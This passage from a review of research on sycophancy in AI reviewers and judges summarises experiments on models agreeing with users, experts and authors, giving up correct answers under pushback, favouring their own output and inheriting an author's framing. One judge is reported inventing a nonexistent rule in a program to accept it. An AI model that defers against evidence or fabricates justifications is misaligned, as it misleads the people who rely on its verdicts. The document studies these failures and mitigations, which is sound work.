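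GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small 3 and Gemma 3 12B agreed more often when a speaker made the claim, whether or not the claim was true. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell true claims from false ones, hardly changed. The new presentation lowered their threshold for agreeing, which is also what a default verdict should shift. A stricter default might undo such a change, at least in a model that adjusts its threshold when told to. It would hurt Llama 3.1 8B, which already rejected more than two thirds of the true claims and became slightly stricter still when judging a speaker.

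The shift isn't necessarily harmful. Suppose GPT-4o mini reviews 900 valid claims and 100 invalid ones at these rates. When it judges a speaker instead of a statement, false rejections fall from 358 to 224 and false clearances rise from 20 to 33. The shift is then an improvement unless a false clearance is more than about ten times as bad as a false rejection. If half of the 1,000 claims are invalid, the shift avoids about 75 false rejections but adds 65 false clearances, so it is an improvement only if a false clearance is less than about 1.1 times as bad as a false rejection.

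Rabbani and colleagues describe the greater leniency as sycophantic, but the second speaker is not the user. The models may have been responding to a difference in what they had to judge rather than to the presence of a person, because a statement that begins "The correct answer to ... is" may set a stricter standard than the question of whether a speaker is correct.

In the experiment, the user also pushed back after each correct verdict, telling the model that its answer was incorrect and that it should reevaluate. Accuracy fell substantially for every model, and on true statements Llama 3.1 8B dropped to 0.1%. Because the user challenged only correct verdicts, accuracy could not have risen. The questions were also yes/no, so a model that believed the message had only one other answer to give. Judging a speaker made some models more vulnerable to this pressure and others less.

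### Experts, tag questions and stated preferences

A claim can also come with a reason to trust the person making it. In *PARROT*, Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions from 13 fields. Each model answered every question twice, in separate prompts. One prompt contained only the question, and the other added a sentence in which a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician, confidently endorsed a wrong option.

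The models varied widely. GPT-5 chose the expert's wrong option on 4% of questions, GPT-4o mini on 18%, Google's Gemma 3 27B on 40%, the original GPT-4 on 80% and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 94%. These rates include questions on which the model would have chosen the same wrong option anyway, so the expert may have had almost no effect on GPT-5. GPT-4, however, answered 72% of the questions correctly without the expert and only 18% with the expert. Larger versions of the same model usually followed the expert less often. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the rate was 94% at 1.5 billion parameters, 69% at 7 billion and 36% at 14 billion.

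Celebi and colleagues also measured the probability that the models gave each option. The expert's sentence raised GPT-4's probability for the wrong option by 0.69 on average and lowered its probability for the correct one by 0.51. A reviewer that reacted this way to an author would often be too confident in its wrong answer for a default verdict to apply.

International law was among the most vulnerable subjects and elementary mathematics among the least, which fits Guo and colleagues' finding that models yield more when their own answers vary. But *PARROT* adds only false claims, so it measures how often models accept false claims and not how often they reject true ones, and a model that ignored every expert, including those who were right, would get an excellent result.

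People can also show what they want to hear without claiming expertise, for instance by ending a sentence with "right?". Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, studied these tag questions with 45 models in July 2026 and with 106 in an enlarged version that October. The prompts concern 20 personal choices, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, and allow only a yes or no reply. Parikh asked about both options in each pair so that a model's preference for one option cancels out.

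On average, models answered yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time. The rate fell to 41% for "Luna is the better choice, right?" and rose to 68% when "maybe?" replaced "right?". The effect of "right?" on agreement was more negative in newer models than in older ones. Among OpenAI's models, it raised agreement by 4 percentage points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol.

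Newer models that resist the tag can still be swayed by a user's stated decision. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less after the tag and 48 points more after the user's decision, although both reveal what the user prefers. Parikh suggests that developers may have trained recent models to resist requests phrased in a certain way, but the experiment can't confirm this. If so, a reviewer could pass a test that uses "right?" and still clear more claims when the author has stated a decision.

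The choice of neutral question also affects the result. When Parikh compared "I should go with Luna, right?" with "Should I go with Luna?", 81 models agreed significantly less when asked the tag question and none agreed more. When the prompt listed both names, 14 agreed less and 12 agreed more. A test of a reviewer prompt could likewise show sycophancy or resistance that depends on the wording of its control condition.

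Some of the agreement was only a tendency to answer yes. When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, the tag's effect on Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 24 points to 6. The resistance in newer models almost always remained. The experiment tests how models respond to the form of a request. It cannot measure false clearances or false rejections, because neither name is correct and a "no" may just be a refusal to choose.

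### Questions in place of assertions

An author's claim usually reaches the reviewer as an assertion, but a program could turn it into a question. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects sycophancy in *Ask Don't Tell*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute. They took 40 yes/no questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and wrote ten assertions for each. The assertions varied in whether the user stated, believed or was convinced of the claim, whether the sentence used "I" or "the user", and whether it affirmed or denied the claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all 440 prompts ten times. Two models then scored every reply for sycophancy from 0 to 15, using criteria that included excessive agreement, flattery and reluctance to disagree.

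Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and replies to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher. Among the assertions, plain statements drew the least sycophancy and statements of conviction drew the most. Assertions worded as "I believe" drew more than those worded as "the user believes". Part of the gap between questions and assertions may come from the scoring, since a neutral question contains no opinion for a model to agree with.

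These results seem to conflict with Parikh's, in which the tentative "maybe?" drew the most agreement, but the two experiments measured different things. Parikh counted yes/no answers, and "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" is a weaker claim that a model could accept for both names. In the version about whether to go with Luna, where that reading is less natural, the gap between "maybe?" and "right?" was still 21 points, down from 27. Confidence therefore has no single effect on agreement. Both experiments show that a model agrees more when the user states a position and adds no tag.

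Dubois and colleagues then tested several ways to reduce sycophancy in responses to the assertions. Telling the model to respond "without being sycophantic" cut the odds of a higher sycophancy score by a factor of about 1.9, based on their statistical model's coefficients. Having the model restate the assertion as a question before replying cut the odds by a factor of 2.6. When a separate model rewrote the assertion as a question and passed on only the question, the factor was 5.4. In another comparison, changing "I believe" to "the user believes" cut the odds by a factor of only about 1.3, while the instruction against sycophancy cut them by a factor of 2.0. Just attributing a claim to a third party may therefore do little to reduce a reviewer model's sycophancy.

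These were chats about matters of opinion, and a lower score doesn't mean fewer false clearances. In its summary of the work, the UK AI Security Institute lists prompts that have a factually correct answer as a topic for future research. In fact-checking, a model that rewrites a claim as a question could also drop a date or a qualification, and the reviewer would then judge a different claim.

Another remedy leaves the author's position in view and asks the model to imagine the reverse. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measures how far agreement shifts when a prompt's wording leans towards or against a claim. In six models, sycophancy was higher when the wording expressed stronger commitment. Telling the models not to be sycophantic reduced it moderately and sometimes backfired. When the models first considered what they would answer if the prompt had suggested the opposite, sycophancy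 fell to nearly zero, and the models still responded to genuine evidence. A reviewer prompt could, for example, ask what verdict the reviewer would give if the author had denied the claim.

### Withholding the author's answer

Hiding the author's position altogether is a more direct protection. In an experiment by Dubois and colleagues, a model rewrote the assertion as a question. Either the same model then replied, with the original assertion still in its prompt, or a second model replied after seeing only the question. The odds of a higher sycophancy score were about half as large when the second model replied. Hiding the assertion probably explains some of that difference, although splitting the work between two models may also have helped.

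The idea of hiding a text from the model that checks it is older than these experiments. Chain-of-Verification, which researchers at Meta published in 2023, has a model draft an answer, write questions that check the facts in it, answer those questions and revise the draft. In one variant, the model answers the questions without seeing the draft, so that it is less likely to repeat the draft's mistakes. The method was meant for a model that checks its own work, but a program can hide another author's text in the same way.

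Having a reviewer derive the answer first offers little protection if it can then change its answer. In Kim and Khashabi's chats, every model had worked out an answer before the challenge arrived, but on average they still gave up a correct one 45% of the time when the challenge included full reasoning. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in Google's PaLM models, which endorsed plainly wrong sums to match a user's opinion even when they could otherwise identify the sums as wrong.

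A program can avoid this by comparing the claim with the reviewer's independent answer, instead of leaving the comparison to the reviewer. In *PARROT*, GPT-4 chose the correct option 72% of the time when it hadn't seen the expert's claim. A program that cleared only the claims matching that answer would clear roughly 72% of the correct claims and reject at least that share of the wrong ones. When GPT-4 saw the expert's claim, it rejected only 20% of the wrong ones.

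Hiding the claim also causes more false rejections. *PARROT* has no figure for correct claims from experts, but if GPT-4 would have accepted all of them, hiding the claim adds 28 false rejections per 100 valid claims and prevents at least 52 false clearances per 100 invalid ones. If nine claims in ten are valid, that is worthwhile only when a false clearance is at least about five times as bad as a false rejection. For GPT-5, which followed the expert on just 4% of questions, hiding the claim would prevent almost no false clearances, and the model's own mistakes would still cause false rejections.

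Withholding too much can also remove useful information. In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, models accepted a correct challenge 66% of the time when it came with full reasoning and 32% of the time when a formal message gave only the answer. A reviewer may need the author's evidence to recognise that a surprising claim is true. A program might therefore pass on the sources but leave out the author's verdict and confidence, which the reviewer needs less. None of these experiments tests that combination on a reviewer.

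### Pushback on current models

Many of the models in these experiments are now old. A report by UNESCO and University College London, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, suggests that the problem persists, despite the low follow rates of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *PARROT*. The researchers presented the report in November 2026 at the COP31 climate conference in Turkey. They asked 15 models about climate science and then disputed the correct answers. IBTimes UK, in *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged*, reported that the models answered about 90% of straightforward questions correctly. Under repeated pushback, their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, and every model eventually agreed with a false claim.

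One of the report's figures is harder to interpret. *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* (Hindustan Times) quotes the report as finding that models changed position at the first mild disagreement "eight times out of 10". *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (TechCentral.ie) took this to mean that eight in ten models did so. IBTimes UK says it means that eight in ten of the changes to a wrong answer came at the first pushback. The IBTimes UK reading fits the other numbers best. If models had abandoned 80% of their correct answers at the first pushback, accuracy would have fallen by about 72 points, more than twice the reported drop.

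These figures pool all 15 models, so they don't show which models gave in quickly or whether the newest took longer. Follow rates in *PARROT* ranged from 4% to 94%, so an average is a poor guide to how any particular reviewer will behave. The finding that every model eventually gave in doesn't contradict GPT-5's result, because *PARROT* applied pressure in one sentence, while the climate researchers kept applying it.

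The climate test was also a chat in which a user rejected the model's answers. Such repeated pressure could affect fact-checking systems in which the author and the reviewer exchange several messages, such as the debates that Sedoc and colleagues set up. The author can't dispute the verdict if the reviewer only reads the claim once and returns a verdict.

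## Experiments on why the reviewer agrees

A reviewer can approve a false claim for several reasons. Hiding the author's opinion should reduce these errors if the reviewer defers to the author, but not if the reviewer lacks the knowledge to judge the claim. The table lists five explanations, each with a result that would support it.

| Explanation | Supporting result |
|---|---|
| Deference to whoever asserts the claim | The reviewer agrees less often when nobody appears to believe the claim, although the claim and the evidence are the same |
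| A general lean towards "yes" or "true" | It tends to accept a claim and also the opposite claim, whoever makes them |
| Not knowing the answer | False clearances cluster on questions where its own answers vary or are wrong |
| Adopting the author's framing | It catches the mistake once it checks the claim against the original problem or sees a rival analysis |
| Favouring its own output | It clears its own mistakes more often than equally bad mistakes by another model |

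Several of these explanations can be true at once, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others. For example, a reviewer may defer to an expert because it can't work out the answer on its own.

### Agreement when the model is unsure

Guo and colleagues tried to separate deference from ignorance by measuring how unsure a model was before anyone disagreed with it. They put each ten-option question, on medicine, economics or business, to six open models 100 times. GPT-5.4 answered a smaller set 50 times. From the replies they calculated the entropy,

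H = −Σ p(a) · log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is the share of replies that chose answer a. Entropy is 0 if every reply is the same, 1 bit if the replies split evenly between two answers, and 2 bits if they split evenly among four.

The model then chose from four of the options, one of which was correct. A second message suggested a fifth option, which was always wrong, and asked the model to choose between that option and its first answer. Guo and colleagues call a switch at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and attribute switches at higher entropy to uncertainty. The table shows how often the seven models switched, on average.

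| Subject | All questions | Answer never varied | Answer varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 31.3% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 26.6% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 12.6% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 19.2% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Uncertainty affects how often models switch their answers, but the size of the effect varies widely between models. Llama 3.3 70B switched its answer on 7% of the economics questions it always answered the same way and on 77% of the others. At the other extreme, Olmo 3.1 32B switched its answer on about 5% of business questions, whether or not it always answered them the same way.

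However, leaving out the uncertain questions lowers the average rate by only 2 to 3 percentage points. This correction reclassifies about 7% of the switching on diagnosis and 20% on economics, so most of what earlier tests would have called sycophancy remains.

"Pure sycophancy" may also be too strong a term for the remainder. In the main experiment, the second message only asked the model to consider an alternative and re-evaluate the question. Nobody said the alternative was right, so there was hardly any opinion to defer to. Some models may have taken the request as a hint that they had made a mistake. Zero entropy doesn't prove that a model knows the answer either, since it can give the same wrong answer 100 times. The switching rates also combine right and wrong first answers.

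Deference does play a part in another version of the test. Models generally switched more often when the message attributed the suggestion to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. On economics questions, this made Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B more likely to switch even when their answers had never varied. In GPT-5.4, attributing the suggestion to an expert instead changed how switching rose with uncertainty. Models also switched more readily, whether or not they were certain, when the suggestion was plausible, namely the wrong option they had chosen most often themselves.

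*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) divides the questions by whether the model's original answer was correct. Models gave in more often when it was wrong, which again suggests that ignorance plays a part, but they also abandoned some correct answers. Appeals to authority increased sycophancy in both groups. Reasoning step by step before answering reduced sycophancy more when the original answer was correct.

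### Finding the cause inside the model

The experiments above change the prompt and observe the answer. Experiments can also intervene inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. If altering some of these numbers changes the answer, those numbers helped cause the original answer.

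Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used this method to test whether a model agrees with false claims in the same way as with true ones. They chose sums and simple facts that the models got right when asked neutrally, so ignorance could not explain why a model agreed with a wrong answer. A user then stated a right or wrong answer. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations in the cases that showed it and subtracted the average of the cases that did not. The difference is a direction in activation space that represents the behaviour.

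In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. Vennemeyer and colleagues then added the direction for false agreement to the model's activations. The model agreed with many more false claims, while its agreement with true claims hardly changed. Subtracting the direction for true agreement mainly changed its agreement with true claims. Two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B, showed the same pattern.

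So a single internal "agree" signal does not produce every yes, at least when the model knows the answer. An intervention of this kind could in principle reduce false clearances without adding false rejections, which a stricter cut-off cannot do. But the two kinds of agreement also differ in whether the claim is true. A model that knows the answer may represent that difference anyway, so part of the separation could come from recognising that a claim is false. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

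In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) mainly used causal mediation analysis to trace how a user's opinion affects a model's answer. They ran the same question twice, once without an opinion and once with a line such as "I believe the answer is (B)". The model answered correctly in the first run and gave the user's wrong answer in the second. The researchers then copied the activations of one small part of the model from the first run into the second, changing nothing else. If this restored the correct answer, that part had carried the user's influence.

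By about layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion had begun to reach the position from which the model produces its answer, but the answer began to form only at layer 17. In a control that supports this order, the researchers gave no opinion but swapped the letters attached to two options. The model correctly changed its letter, and copying activations from before layer 17 made almost no difference, so the early signal was specific to the opinion.

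The signal travelled through a few attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. The researchers disabled these heads to see what the model stopped doing, a method called ablation. Disabling a small set of early heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement in Llama, with little loss of accuracy on questions that included no opinion. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the signal spread across more heads.

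Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the question had no options, when the opinion came in a later message, and when the user described an answer without naming it. These heads were less important when the user wrote only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and only four of the top ten were the same. Several of the heads that mattered only in this case strongly encoded the model's original correct answer, which suggests that they suppress it. A remedy for agreement with stated opinions may therefore fail when the user objects without offering an alternative.

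Chen, Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly on its own and wrongly when given the opinion, so their results explain how deference works when it occurs, but not how common it is. Every opinion in the main test was false, so disabling the same heads might also make a model ignore an author who is right. The largest of the three models had 9 billion parameters, and much larger ones may work differently.

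### Checking the claim on the author's terms

A reviewer can check a claim carefully and still miss the mistake because it has accepted the author's account of what needs checking. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) call this frame inheritance in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their experiments, a proposer solved programming problems or puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require finding a rule in a few example grids and applying it to a new one. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In some versions, a critic as strong as the proposer agreed or disagreed with the solution before the judge decided.

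Claude Opus then read transcripts and answered a questionnaire about how each verdict came about. When critics had endorsed a wrong solution, Claude Opus found frame inheritance in 85% to 100% of its reviews, meaning that the critics had checked the solution against the proposer's rule or breakdown of the problem instead of the problem itself.

That range covers both types of task but comes from few cases. The review included every puzzle transcript from two pairs of models. According to the published error rates, these transcripts contained about 10 wrong endorsements by Gemini 3.1 Pro as critic and 24 by Claude Opus 4.6. For the programming problems, the reviewers drew a sample from two of the three pairs. No person had checked the labels, and some of the transcripts Claude Opus labelled came from its own family of models.

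The weaker judges' pattern depended more on the task. On the puzzles, 89% to 100% of their false clearances showed frame inheritance. On the programming problems, the share for Qwen3.5-35B was 9% to 51%, depending on the format. Two other judges, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B, mostly took shortcuts on those problems, often restating the proposer's claims as if that checked them.

One puzzle shows how a careful check can go wrong. The proposer described the output as four copies of the input, two of them flipped, arranged in quadrants. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, compared rows of the solution with this description, found that they matched, and accepted a grid with 165 wrong cells. One of the example grids contradicted the description, but the judge never checked that example. In another run with a critic, the judge tested one of the critic's objections on all five examples and rejected the solution.

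Experiments that change what the judge sees give stronger evidence than labels do. The table shows Opus 4.5's errors as a share of all the puzzles it judged.

| What the judge saw | False clearances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| The solution alone | 16.0% | 21.0% |
| The solution and the proposer's arguments | 27.7% | 2.5% |
| The same plus a critic's arguments | 18.5% | 0.8% |

The proposer's arguments made the judge accept more solutions, both correct and incorrect. Total errors fell from 37% to 30%, so withholding the arguments would be better only if accepting an incorrect solution (a false clearance) were more than about 1.6 times as bad as rejecting a correct one (a false rejection). Adding a critic removed most of the extra false clearances without bringing back the false rejections. We would expect this if the proposer's framing had misled the judge, but the critic's knowledge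 and second opinion could also have helped. The extra text is unlikely to be the whole reason, because in the one programming pair where a critic helped, replacing the critic with a second, independent advocate did not produce the same gain.

A critic doesn't help if the judge dismisses its objections without checking them. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when no critic took part, but in only 16% to 31% when one did. In one case, the critic correctly pointed out that the proposer's program gave the wrong output for an input of zero. The judge responded with a table in which it claimed that the program had a special rule for zero, which it did not, and accepted the program as correct with 99% confidence.

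### Looking for a general lean towards yes

People tend to agree with survey statements whatever the statements say, which is called acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for it, including GPT-4o, on nine tasks based on legal texts. For example, Braun asked neutrally whether a clause was "valid" or "void", and also asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" A model that leans towards yes should call more clauses valid when asked "Is this clause valid?" than when asked the neutral question.

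In English, the opposite happened in all five models. GPT-4o chose the option corresponding to "void" 37% of the time when both options were listed, and answered "no" 63% of the time when asked the yes/no question. German and Polish showed no consistent pattern.

Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no", whatever it implies. His figures for the "disagree" version suggest another reading. In that version "no" means that the clause is valid, and GPT-4o answered "no" 43% of the time, compared with 63% for the equivalent option under the neutral wording. The other four models show the same drop. In every version, the models moved away from calling the clause valid, whether that took a "yes" or a "no". There are two possible explanations, neither of which is a lean towards agreement. The models may tend to reject a statement they are asked to judge. Or they may tend to choose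 whichever option comes first, which in the neutral question was always "valid", and the yes/no versions would remove that advantage.

Studies of truth bias, the tendency to take statements as honest whether or not they are, suggest the opposite. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Markowitz and Hancock's 2024 finding of truth-bias rates between 67% and 99% in early models. It also cites 2025 research that found average rates of 71.0% for ordinary models and 59.3% for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The difference was not consistent across models. If half of the statements were honest, 59.3% would be only a mild bias toward judging statements honest.

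Both findings can be right, because deciding whether somebody is being honest is a different task from deciding whether a contract clause is void. Models also differed in the experiment by Rabbani and colleagues, where three of the five accepted more answers when they were attributed to a speaker than when they were presented as bare statements. A lean towards "yes" or "no" therefore seems to depend on the model and the question. Developers can check for it by giving their reviewer each claim and its opposite with the same prompt.

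### Favouring its own output

When the same model writes and reviews an answer, it may overlook a mistake because it prefers its own answers, as several studies have reported, or because the question is too hard for it. If the question is too hard, it should also overlook the same mistake in anyone else's answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations by repeating four earlier experiments with a control. They first had a judge compare its own inferior answer with a better one, then replaced the judge's answer with an equally inferior one from another model. They counted a result as self-preference only if the judge favored its own inferior answer more than the other model's.

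The control removed much of the apparent bias, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of being the better one, on average, and gave other models' wrong answers a chance 7.6 percentage points higher. On open-ended requests, however, Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers over those of other models by 22.9 points. The introduction attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, but the abstract uses that figure differently, so the individual comparisons are a safer guide.

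A reviewer might also favour a text because the prompt says who wrote it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from the same list of 200, so the judges had no writing style to recognise, and then rated one another's selections from 1 to 7. When the judges didn't know whose selection they were rating, seven gave their own a higher average. This preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and each judge's severity, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

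The researchers then labelled selections as the judge's "own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The judge's selections averaged 4.92 when labelled as its own and 4.50 when labelled as another model's. Other models' selections averaged 4.91 and 4.48 under the same labels. Scores therefore depended on the label rather than the real source. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, which generally raised scores compared with the unlabelled ratings, while the other label generally lowered them.

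Neither experiment had a reviewer judge individual factual claims. Roytburg and colleagues used pairs of answers, and the story selections had no correct rating. Even so, there is little reason to tell a reviewer that it wrote the claim. Telling it that another model wrote it might make it stricter, but Chae and colleagues could not test whether being stricter makes a judge more accurate.

### The causes a default verdict can reach

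A default of "refuted when uncertain" only applies when the reviewer is uncertain, and ignorance is the cause of agreement most likely to make it uncertain. Figures from Guo and colleagues give a rough estimate of how often the default could help. On business questions, about 60% of GPT-5.4's switches came on questions where its answers had varied, so a program that rejected the suggestion in all those cases would have prevented them. For Gemma 3 27B on medical diagnosis, the share was only about 11%, because the model gave in often but rarely varied its answers. Every suggestion in the experiment was wrong, so the data cannot show how many correct ones the program would also have rejected. The estimate also assumes a program that sees many answers, not a reviewer that has to detect its own uncertainty.

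A default verdict could also correct a general lean towards yes, but it would cause more false rejections in a model that already leans towards no, as Braun's five models did in English.

Deference is harder to correct with a default verdict. In the models that Chen, Ying and colleagues examined, the opinion shaped the answer as it formed, so a default that relies on the final probabilities acts too late. A program could instead measure the reviewer's uncertainty before showing it the author's opinion, and apply the default to the questions where its answers varied. This would catch cases in which an expert sways an unsure model, but would miss models such as Mistral 3.2 24B, which an expert could sway even on questions the model had always answered the same way.

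A default verdict doesn't help with frame inheritance because it applies only when the reviewer is uncertain. The judge that accepted the grid with 165 wrong cells had checked it and found no discrepancy, so it had no reason to be uncertain. Instructing the reviewer to test the claim against the original evidence addresses the cause more directly, as does using an independent critic. But looking harder for faults can also lead to false objections. The critics studied by Elasky and colleagues objected to a correct solution in 0.8% to 1.7% of the puzzles but in 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming problems, where they could make a faulty trace of the code look convincing.

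## Reviewer verdicts measured against known answers

Researchers need items whose correct verdict they know to measure how often a reviewer makes each kind of error. Reviewers do well on such tests when they can compare an answer with the correct one, but they often do much worse when they have to find the fault themselves. Some reject too many answers rather than too few.

### Marking with the right answer in view

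In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had eleven language models mark answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect. The models were given the accepted answers, so they mostly had to compare two short texts. Three human markers found this easy, agreeing with their own majority verdict 98.5% of the time on average.

The study describes each judge with two numbers. With probability P_c, the judge gives the right verdict. In the remaining cases it answers "correct" with probability P_+, whatever the truth. It follows that

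TPR = P_c + (1 − P_c) · P_+ and TNR = P_c + (1 − P_c) · (1 − P_+).

The table gives the published estimates for four judges and the rates they imply.

| Judge | P_c | P_+ | Implied TPR | Implied TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 96.0% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 98.7% | 88.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 99.7% | 66.3% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 74.1% | 93.9% |

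Most of the judges had a P_+ well above 0.5, and Thakur and colleagues conclude that language models tend to judge positively when in doubt. But they didn't measure doubt. P_+ shows only whether a judge's mistakes leaned towards acceptance or rejection, and JudgeLM's leaned towards rejection.

The judges that agreed best with people still rejected more right answers than they cleared wrong ones. This is compatible with leniency because, under the two-number model, false rejections outnumber false clearances whenever the share of right answers is higher than P_+, which is 69% for GPT-4 Turbo.

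Even when they could see the accepted answers, the judges had trouble with answers that were nearly right. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gave "Edward" instead of "Edward VI".

### Fourteen reviewers and 366 faulty programs

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder task, in which many different answers can be right and the reviewer has no answer key. The task is based on 366 incorrect Python programs that high-school students wrote for 69 assignments. Fourteen models each wrote comments to help the students fix their mistakes. The same models then reviewed all the comments, including their own, and classified each as valid or invalid.

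Human experts labelled the comments of six author models as valid or invalid. A comment was valid if it pointed out a real mistake, proposed an improvement or explained the code. It was invalid if its advice was wrong or it referred to code that the program did not contain. Of the 5,973 comments, 453 (about 7.6%) were invalid.

Most of the reviewers had a TPR above 96% and a TNR below 25%, a pattern Jain and colleagues call agreeableness bias. It is easy to overlook because the reviewers' accuracy seems high. With a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, a reviewer would give the right verdict on 90.6% of these comments, but a program that cleared everything would be right on 92.4%. Using the reviewer would lower the share of cleared comments that are invalid from 7.6% to 6.0%.

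A lenient reviewer also overestimates how many of the author model's comments are valid. Of GPT-4's comments, 86.5% were valid, and a reviewer with the same two rates would approve about 93.2% of them. Most of the estimates in the study were too high, but the largest error was an underestimate. Of Qwen Coder Plus's comments, 92.8% were valid, but one reviewer approved only 75.2% of them.

### A stricter reviewer with the same sensitivity

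Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest TNR of the fourteen, 53.5%, and the lowest TPR, 83.8%. Jain and colleagues do not calculate sensitivity, but it follows from their rates if we assume the usual two bell curves of equal width. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reviewer at the typical limits, a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%.

| Reviewer | TPR | TNR | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the typical limits | 96.0% | 25.0% | 1.08 | −1.21 |
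| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 1.07 | −0.45 |

By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro is stricter than the others but no better at telling valid comments from invalid ones. The comparison is rough because the limits do not describe any particular model. The curves may also have unequal widths, as Cacioli found for other models. If the slope were 0.6, which is within Cacioli's range, loosening Gemini's threshold until its TNR fell to 25% would give it a TPR of about 93%, and the lenient reviewer would be slightly better at telling valid comments from invalid ones.

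On the 5,973 labelled comments, Gemini's rates would mean about 129 fewer false clearances and about 673 more false rejections. Those rates would be better only if a false clearance were more than about five times as bad as a false rejection, which might be true of feedback that could confuse a beginner.

### Missing a fault and deferring to the author

A low TNR may mean that the reviewers deferred to the author or that they could not find the faults. No reviewer caught very many of the invalid comments, and all fourteen missed some of the same ones. Jain and colleagues give the share missed by all fourteen as 26% in one place and 29% in another. If each reviewer independently caught 20% of invalid comments, all fourteen would miss only about 4%. The reviewers evidently tended to miss the same comments, which could be because they had the same gaps in skill or the same inclination to agree.

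The prompt makes both possible. It attributes the comments to a teaching assistant, which may have given them authority, although it also warns that they may be invalid. It then tells the reviewer to compare the student's program with the teaching assistant's corrected version. The author model wrote that version too, so a reviewer that followed the instruction would partly be checking the author model's comments against that model's own idea of the mistake. This could lead to the frame inheritance that Elasky and colleagues described.

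Jain and colleagues did not test the same comments under a different label or without the author's correction, so their results don't show whether hiding the author would help.

### Letting four reviewers overrule ten

Combining the 14 reviewers by majority vote helped little. A comment passed if at least 8 reviewers called it valid, and the TNR was only 19.2%. Jain and colleagues then tried a minority veto, in which four "invalid" votes were enough to remove a comment. This rule had a TNR of 30.9% and a TPR of 95.5%.

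Those rates give a d' of about 1.20, so the veto may discriminate slightly better than a typical single reviewer. Pooling votes can improve discrimination by averaging out individual errors, but it cannot remove errors that the reviewers share. Even a rule that let any single reviewer reject a comment would catch at most 74% of the invalid comments. It would also reject about 42% of the valid ones, because the fourteen reviewers unanimously approved only 58% of them.

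The study also measured the effect of missing votes. Reviewers returned no usable verdict in 9.7% of cases, for example because they misquoted the comment or invented a label such as "partially valid". The majority rule effectively counted each missing vote as "invalid", since a comment needed eight explicit approvals. Jain and colleagues scored each rule by comparing the share of an author model's comments that the rule approved with the share that people had approved. The majority rule's largest error was 14.8 percentage points. It fell to 4.8 points after the researchers used looser text matching to recover missing votes, which left 3.5% missing.

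The veto hardly changed, because it counts only explicit votes to reject. Its largest error after the repair was 2.8 points. A rule that required ten "valid" votes did slightly worse. When every reviewer votes, that rule is the same as a veto by five reviewers. But if a comment receives nine approvals, one rejection and four missing votes, the ten-vote rule rejects it even though the veto would accept it.

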